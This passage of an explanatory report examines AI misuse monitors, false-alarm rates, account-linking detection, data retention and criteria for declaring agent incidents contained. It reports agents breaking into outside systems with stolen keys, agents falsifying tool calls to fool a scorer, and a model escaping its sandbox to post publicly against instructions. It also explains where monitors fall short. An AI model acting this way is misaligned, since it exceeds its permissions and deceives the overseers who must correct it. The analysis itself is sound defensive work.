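| 0.01% | 93 | about 100 | 48% |

The two middle rates are the Iris probe's on ordinary coding sessions, at its normal and stricter settings. Assuming 93% detection throughout is generous, because a stricter setting also misses more. On the single requests, the stricter setting lowered the probe's detection rate from 78.7% to 67.6%.

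False alarms also reduce how much misuse analysts actually find. Suppose the company's analysts have time to read 500 alarms. At a 5% false alarm rate, that is about 1% of all the alarms, so if they pick at random they will find roughly one of the 100 cases of misuse. A detector that catches only 60% of misuse but has a 0.01% false alarm rate would raise 160 alarms, and the analysts could read them all and find 60 cases. A company that publishes the 93% detection rate without disclosing how many alarms go unread would greatly overstate how well its monitoring works.

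People also stop trusting a detector that is usually wrong. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. By that standard, even the last row of the table is barely acceptable.

A common remedy is to check in stages, as Anthropic did when it searched its old transcripts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. In the invented example, a probe with a 5% false alarm rate would pass about 50,000 sessions to the expensive second-stage model, which would read only a twentieth of the traffic. To leave 100 false alarms, that model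 would have to clear 99.8% of the harmless sessions it received. If it also flagged 90% of the real cases it received, the company would find 84 of the 100.

Clearing 99.8% is harder than it sounds, because those 50,000 sessions are the harmless ones that look most like misuse. Many would come from security staff testing their own company's systems. A false alarm rate measured on ordinary office work is a poor guide to how well the second stage would handle these sessions.

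To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a company would need about 30,000 harmless sessions without a single false alarm. One of the text monitors in the probe study raised no false alarms on the 3,217 coding sessions, but Alfano and colleagues calculate that its true rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms in a million sessions.

When misuse is rare, almost all unflagged sessions would be harmless even without a detector. In the example, the chance that a session involves misuse is 1 in 10,000 with no detector and about 1 in 136,000 when a detector raises no alarm. An organisation that reports that 99.99% of its unflagged sessions are harmless has therefore shown almost nothing about its monitor. After a known break-in, misuse is far more likely to begin with, so the detection rate matters much more.

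### How rarely people watch agents live

People who set an agent a task seldom watch it work, although they know what they asked for and could in principle notice misuse without any of these detectors. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers rarely watched an agent live, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it worked. Those who did look mostly glanced at the screen. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as a run that was taking unusually long.

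The developers put their effort in before and after the run. They listed things the agent must not delete, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that small tasks made live watching seem unnecessary. Some developers also gained little from watching live, because correcting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track and they had to stop it and start again.

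Developers did most of their checking at the end, and they took shortcuts there too. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Neither check would reveal that an agent had used a password it found along the way, and the report it produced could still work perfectly.

The study is small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and were mostly about mistakes, not misuse. But the developers were experienced and had reason to know how agents fail, so less experienced people are unlikely to watch more closely. Watching live is even less realistic for runs as long as the ones behind Anthropic's break-ins.

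A company that counts human supervision as monitoring should therefore find out how often the human looked. If a developer glances at one action in 50, a human sees only about 2% of actions live, however good the developer is at spotting trouble.

### Linking activity across accounts

A person watching one agent would also miss misuse spread over many sessions. So would a probe or a transcript reader that judges each session by itself. In the spying campaign of September 2025, Anthropic had to connect the sessions afterwards. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that tries to do this live. "Stateful" means that it remembers earlier requests. It works in four steps:

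1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Software converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then adds the request to the closest group of earlier ones, or starts a new group.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If the new request is fairly suspicious, or the group's highest scores add up to enough, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

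The second step is fast because the software compares each request with one average per group, not with every earlier transcript. Few requests reach the fourth step. As a result, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations taken from public collections of agent and web-chat records. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

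| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Account-linking | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Account-linking | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts helps, but both monitors did worse when there was more harmless traffic, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of linking narrows as that traffic grows. They tested up to 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, while the invented company above has about 10,000. The study doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain at that scale.

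At a looser setting and the 100-to-1 ratio, the better monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, the better monitor would refuse about 1,170 of the harmless ones. A real service could not refuse that many, so it would more likely use the monitor to choose which accounts to investigate.

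Both monitors ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. Newer models would probably improve all of these figures, so the difference between the two monitors is more informative than either one's detection rate.

The researchers also had six people who knew fully how the monitor worked attack it for two months, and used the results to improve it. They found that the monitor also helped against people working alone, because someone who keeps trying to get past a model's safeguards tends to reuse similar requests, even from new accounts. Brown and colleagues still say a determined attacker could complete part of a task unnoticed.

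The monitor can link only the accounts it has access to. If a group uses one company's model for half of an operation and another company's for the rest, each company has half of the evidence.

### Privacy and zero data retention

Linking requests over days or weeks requires storing them. Many banks, hospitals and law firms had chosen their AI supplier on the condition that it not store their requests, an arrangement called zero data retention. The AI company analyses prompts and responses and then discards them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

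On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, even to organisations that already had it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the retention period for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as 30 days.

Anthropic's reason for storing data was misuse spread over many sessions and accounts, the problem Brown and colleagues had studied. Stored data also helps reveal stolen passwords, because a thief's requests may look normal until someone compares them with what the real user does.

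The customers had good reasons too. A hospital's prompts may contain patients' records, and a law firm's may contain privileged advice. Some of these organisations must follow rules about who may read such material, and an intruder could steal any extra copy held by an AI company. Every customer bears that risk, though perhaps one session in 10,000 involves misuse.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the customer can keep the stored activity in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of that activity for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The customer's own staff review any flags, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the data.

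OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against an account, and the customer can share more information if it wants to appeal.

The two designs suit different threats. If an outsider has stolen a bank's password, it makes sense to alert the bank, which wants to catch the thief and has the records to do it. If the misuse comes from the bank's own staff, or from a company set up for the purpose, the alert may go to the people responsible. Anthropic doesn't say what happens if a customer ignores an alert. OpenAI would at least know that there had been an alert, but it can't check whether it was a false alarm without the content. Many alerts are likely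 to be false alarms, so cutting off customers on that signal alone would be unfair to many of them.

Both designs also make it harder to search old records, which is how Anthropic found its agents' January break-in. Anthropic could search the records of a customer's agents only if the customer had kept those records and cooperated. A government that wants developers to investigate past incidents should probably require customers to keep these records for a set period, even if nobody outside the company may read them without permission.

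Even so, customer-held storage seems much better than zero data retention for catching misuse, and better than storage at the AI company for privacy. It may also allow more organisations to be monitored, since those that would have refused to let Anthropic keep a copy of their data for 30 days can now accept monitoring. Anthropic was still rolling out the system in phases in the autumn, according to its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. Until it is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. By Anthropic's own argument, that leaves a temporary gap in its ability to detect misuse spread over time.

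Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Help Net Security points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, so they will need the false alarm rate to plan. A bank whose employees run 20,000 agent sessions a month would get about 1,000 false alarms at a 5% rate and two at 0.01%.

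## Autumn 2026: deciding that an incident is contained

After a detector flags a misbehaving agent, somebody has to decide when the incident is over. Containment stops the misbehavior, but removing what the intruder left behind, such as an extra account, is a further step called eradication. Companies can get this wrong even when they respond promptly, as OpenAI did in early July, when its repair lasted only two days.

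NIST, the US standards agency, published its current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*, in 2025. The previous guide dates from a time when most incidents were narrow and a response usually took a day or two. It treated containment, eradication and recovery as one phase. The current guide divides that work between two functions, Respond and Recover, and NIST warns in it that recovery often takes weeks or months. It leaves out detailed procedures because these now change too often and vary too much between organisations for a fixed document.

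Under the guide, investigators should establish the sequence of events, the machines and data involved in each, and the underlying cause. The guide builds on NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework, which myctrl.tools' *RC — Recover* reproduces in part. An organisation following the framework verifies its restored systems and declares the end of recovery "based on criteria", but that wording doesn't specify the criteria. The incidents of 2026 suggest six tests, and failing a later one can mean starting again.

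### Are all the affected accounts, machines, keys and copies on the list?

Responders can't close a route or cancel a key they don't know about, so for an ordinary break-in they list the accounts, machines, passwords and keys that the intruder used, and every copy of the data taken. For an agent, the list should also include its saved notes, any messages it left for other agents, and the model itself.

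OpenAI's response in July shows how easily a model version can be left off the list of what to shut down. According to OpenAI, staff had reported by 23 July that all work involving the family of research models behind the attack had stopped. Six days later, on 29 July, OpenAI shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been getting little traffic. OpenAI does not report that this version did any harm.

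Ecologists can estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two searches, and the same method works for such lists. Suppose one team searches the agents' transcripts and finds 20 affected items, while another searches the servers and finds 18, of which 15 are also on the first list. The second team found three quarters of the first team's items, so its 18 items are probably about three quarters of a total of 24. Together the teams have found 23, so about one is missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same items, which might include an account that an agent created and never used again.

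### Is every route closed and everything left behind removed?

OpenAI's second repair went much further than its first. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI later removed Artifactory, the package store, from that research environment and moved the saved versions of the research models into restricted storage.

Removing the store closed a route that the first repair had only patched. This matters more with agents than with human intruders, because a company may start the same model on the same task the next morning. If the task caused the trouble, the company should fix the task too. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from the 22% of the test that no model had solved. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the agents' reason to look for a workaround.

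A company should then try the closed route itself. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. But a persistent agent doesn't choose its attempts at random, and it can make far more than 300. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research systems, which is a more realistic test.

NIST tells organisations to balance quick recovery against the need to watch the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. Organisations usually gain less from watching an agent, because its transcript already records what it was trying to do. Copying the disks before cleaning them preserves most of the other evidence.

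### Do the records cover the whole period?

The period to check starts when the access became possible, which may be long before its first known use. If a key was in a shared file from May and an agent used it in September, investigators need login records from May onwards. They also need records from every outside system the agent reached.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review of the Hugging Face attack, shows one way to measure how much of the agents' activity the transcripts capture. The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.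 Many transcripts had small gaps, however, so they recorded only a little over 90% of what agents did there. Any company with two records of the same activity can run this check in an afternoon.

The review also found that agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, which a coverage figure would not show. The cases the reviewers noticed were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But the reviewers could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI said that the tampering it saw never reached its monitors' logs, which can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the reviewers received. Either way, investigators should compare the transcripts with server logs that the agent couldn't reach before anyone declares the incident contained.

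### Would the repaired monitor catch it this time?

A company can test a repaired monitor on the incident that the old one missed. OpenAI did something like this with a model built for very long tasks, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model misbehaved during limited use inside the company. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

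Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one miss, the model connected to machines it had no good reason to access, and tried and failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every program it had permission to stop on its machine. Rating that miss as low severity seems too lenient, because the damage was avoided only when the command timed out before running, and the monitor did nothing to prevent it.

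OpenAI published no counts, so outsiders can't estimate the monitor's detection rate. It also warns that a rerun may not reproduce the original behaviour, because models act partly at random. Anthropic saw this when it restarted its research model from points in the transcript of the model's break-in. The model had originally stopped once it recognised a real company, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

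This variation makes reruns less informative than they look. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident with two newer models, the models took harmful actions about 30% of the time. At that rate, 40 reruns would give a monitor only about 12 harmful runs to catch. A monitor that caught all 12 could still have a true detection rate as low as 78%. Feeding the original transcript to the monitor avoids this variation, but tests it on only one example. It makes sense to do both, and to add harmless sessions, since a monitor that flags everything would pass either test.

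The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for withdrawing the model but objected that the replay tested the wrong thing. It showed that the safeguards now caught most attempts, but he had hoped to learn that the model rarely made them. He also wanted to know why the old system had detected the behaviour only afterwards, and how the new one would catch unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI had done some training to reduce the attempts, but he is right that its published replay results don't show how well this worked. A replay supports the narrow but useful claim that the company would now notice the same incident.

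OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The replay covered the model's everyday use inside the company, so it gave no assurance about the security tests, where other safeguards were switched off.

### Do the affected organisations' logs agree?

The developer and the organisation that its agent entered hold different records, so each can check the other's. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were tracing the same stolen credentials and the same account on an outside storage service. Because their investigations had started from different evidence, this match strongly suggests that they were looking at the same incident.

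A match between the two sides' lists is weaker evidence that they found all of the activity, since both could have missed the same part. The comparison works best if each side writes down the times, accounts and files it knows about before seeing the other's list. If the developer sends its list first, the other side may search only for what is on it.

A company also needs a place for outsiders to report what they have found. NIST recommends monitoring such reports carefully and taking them seriously, giving the example of a complaint that the organisation's systems are attacking the sender's. Hugging Face was in almost exactly that position, except that it didn't know whom to tell.

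### Has a stated period of watching passed?

Something left behind after an incident may do no harm for days. OpenAI's stolen signing key went unused for six days until agents from a different test found it. A company watching only the original agents for a week would have missed this.

How long to watch depends on how soon a leftover key or account would probably be used. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one remains. Suppose also that half of such leftovers come into use within a week and half of the rest in each following week, and that the monitor catches 90% of uses. After one week with no detected use, the chance that something remains is 12%. After four such weeks it is 3.8%, and improving the monitor would then help more than waiting longer. Another four weeks would lower the chance only to 2.5%, and no amount of waiting would take it below 2.4% unless the monitor had more than one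 chance to catch the intruder.

A quiet period is weak evidence of containment if the agents are switched off. The company has to restart the same kind of work under close watch, and should count the quiet period from then. In the meantime, it can set alerts on cancelled keys, since nobody has a good reason to use one. Microsoft learnt that it had shut out Storm-0558 partly from the group's attempts to get back in. OpenAI is adding decoys of its own to its research systems.

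The announcement should also include how long monitoring has lasted. OpenAI wrote of its long-running model that it had seen no "serious circumvention of safeguards" since restoring access "several weeks ago". An approximate period is better than none, but the statement would be more useful with a start date, the number of sessions, and a count of the circumventions that OpenAI didn't consider serious.

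### An invented incident

A parcel company asks an agent to find out why deliveries from a warehouse owned by another firm are late. On 1 September the agent finds a key in an old script and uses it to enter the warehouse firm's stock system without permission. It creates an account there and copies a file of 6,000 customers' addresses to a shared folder. An alert reaches the parcel company's staff at 14:00 on 4 September, and they stop the run 20 minutes later.

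| Date | What the company knows | What it can say in public |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | The run has stopped. Nobody has finished a search | "We stopped an AI agent that had entered a supplier's system without permission. We don't yet know everything it did." |
| 6 September | Two searches agree on one key, one new account and one copied file | "The agent copied a file of 6,000 customers' addresses. We are still checking for anything else." |
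| 7 September | The key, the account and the copy are gone, and 300 attempts to repeat the entry have failed | "We have closed the access we know about." |
| 9 September | The supplier's login records go back to May, when someone put the key in the script. Its records of opened files start on 3 September | "For 1 and 2 September, we know which files the agent opened only from the agent's own transcript." |
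| 11 September | The repaired monitor flags the original transcript. In 40 reruns the agent misbehaves 12 times, and the monitor flags all 12 | "Our monitor took three days to raise an alarm. In tests, it now flags the same behaviour while the agent is running." |
| 14 September | The supplier's log shows three logins with the key, and the transcript shows two | "The supplier's records show a login that we can't explain. We are treating the incident as open." |
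| 17 September | The third login came from a second run, started by an overnight schedule. It read a list of door codes | "A second run of the agent also read a file of door codes, which the supplier has changed. Our earlier statement was incomplete." |
| 15 October | Both companies have watched for 28 days, with the agent back at work, and seen nothing more | "We consider the incident contained." |

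On 7 September the company could easily have announced that the incident was over, because it had found everything in the transcript, closed the route and tested the repair. But both of its searches had started from the run that raised the alarm, so neither was likely to find the overnight run. The supplier's login count exposed the mistake. After 14 September the company had to repeat the earlier tests for the second run, and the 28 days began only when it had finished.

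The final statement should give its grounds:

> We consider the incident contained. Between 1 and 4 September, two runs of one AI agent entered our supplier's stock system without permission. They opened two files, one holding 6,000 customers' addresses and the other door codes. We found no other misuse in the transcripts of both runs or in the supplier's login records since May. The supplier has no record of which files were opened before 3 September. Neither company saw further access between 17 September and 15 October, while the agent was doing similar work. The supplier has checked this statement.

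The statement is about 90 words long and shows readers where there might still be a mistake. If the supplier had kept no login records, the company could never have discovered or explained the third login. It could then have said only that it had closed the access it knew about and could not determine whether there had been more.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The parcel company stopped its agent 20 minutes after the alert. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let a run continue although they understood much of what it was doing, and OpenAI has since changed its rules. It now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page the responders at any hour. If the responders can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

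Like the US presumption of breach for health data, the rule now counts doubt against the agent. It also means a tired engineer doesn't have to argue for a pause in the middle of the night.

If both steps take their full time, an agent gets an hour, enough for 7,200 commands at two a second. It could get longer if the responder is absent, so OpenAI is working on a system that would shut a test down automatically if nobody answered a page within a short time. It is also building tools to stop every run of a given type at once.

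The new rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as a false alert. On 27 June, a responder who thought "this is what the test does" could have called the alert false and still complied with the rule. Requiring responders to show that the agent had permission for the specific action would be safer.

The new rule covers stopping, but OpenAI is less clear about restarting. It says its new response plan will specify who can approve restoration, but it doesn't name that person or team. With the long-running model, the monitor can pause a session, and the user can let it continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, so for anything severe, approval should probably come from someone who doesn't need the results.

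### Who should judge

Companies have good reasons to investigate themselves, because they can start at once, have the transcripts and understand their own systems. Anthropic published its first three incidents a week after it began searching its records, sooner than any outsider could have arranged access. It encouraged other laboratories to do the same. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings in OpenAI's investigation, although OpenAI says it retained such experts to assist its outside lawyers.

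Companies also worry about leaking secrets, including ones that would help competitors. Each outside investigator with access is another possible target for thieves. METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. Based on its own assessment of its systems, METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Critics of self-investigation argue that the company has an interest in the answer and chooses what to publish. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published by The Decoder, reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Anthropic's experience partly supports the critics. Its staff found the January break-in only because they were gathering transcripts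 for METR, so the prospect of an outside review improved the company's own investigation before the review began.

The review of the Hugging Face attack was the largest test of the idea so far. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the first data proved inadequate. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all.

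Wijk and colleagues could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved. There was far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made errors and that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

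The review does not establish whether the incident was contained. It officially covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all its data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI's alert and clean-up came after that. The agreement also excluded the extent of the break-in, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review's length as 91 pages, against 37 for OpenAI's own report. OpenAI is still the main public source on containment, though a reader could easily mistake the review for an independent check on the whole incident.

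METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers all four break-ins that Anthropic has disclosed and gives METR transcripts from outside the period when they happened. It also lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents by early December.

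Two other METR reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms of a review matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. In mid-October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would get the same access to internal systems as employees.

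More access did not mean that the public saw more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, rather than about security. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Reviewers of containment need at least the same right, so that readers can tell an unsupported conclusion from one whose support is secret.

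Several parties could reasonably share the judgement. The developer should stop the agent and make the first list, because nobody else can do it in time. Each affected organisation should decide whether its own systems are clean, and the developer shouldn't announce containment without its agreement. For severe incidents, outsiders should then check the developer's list and replay, with enough access to search for items the developer missed. This would take longer, but the 28 days of watching leave time for it.

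### Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

State laws in the US require some reporting but do little to establish whether an incident is over. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it does not have to include proof of containment.

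The definition is also narrow, mainly covering incidents that kill or injure people, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that copies files from a statistics portal would probably not qualify, even if nobody noticed for a long time.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The short deadline gives regulators early notice, but no developer could pass the six tests in three days. Regulators would need a second report, perhaps a month or two later, for evidence of containment.

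Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, may come closer to providing one. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. An auditor could ask for the list of affected accounts, the replay results and the other side's logs for each incident the developer had declared closed.
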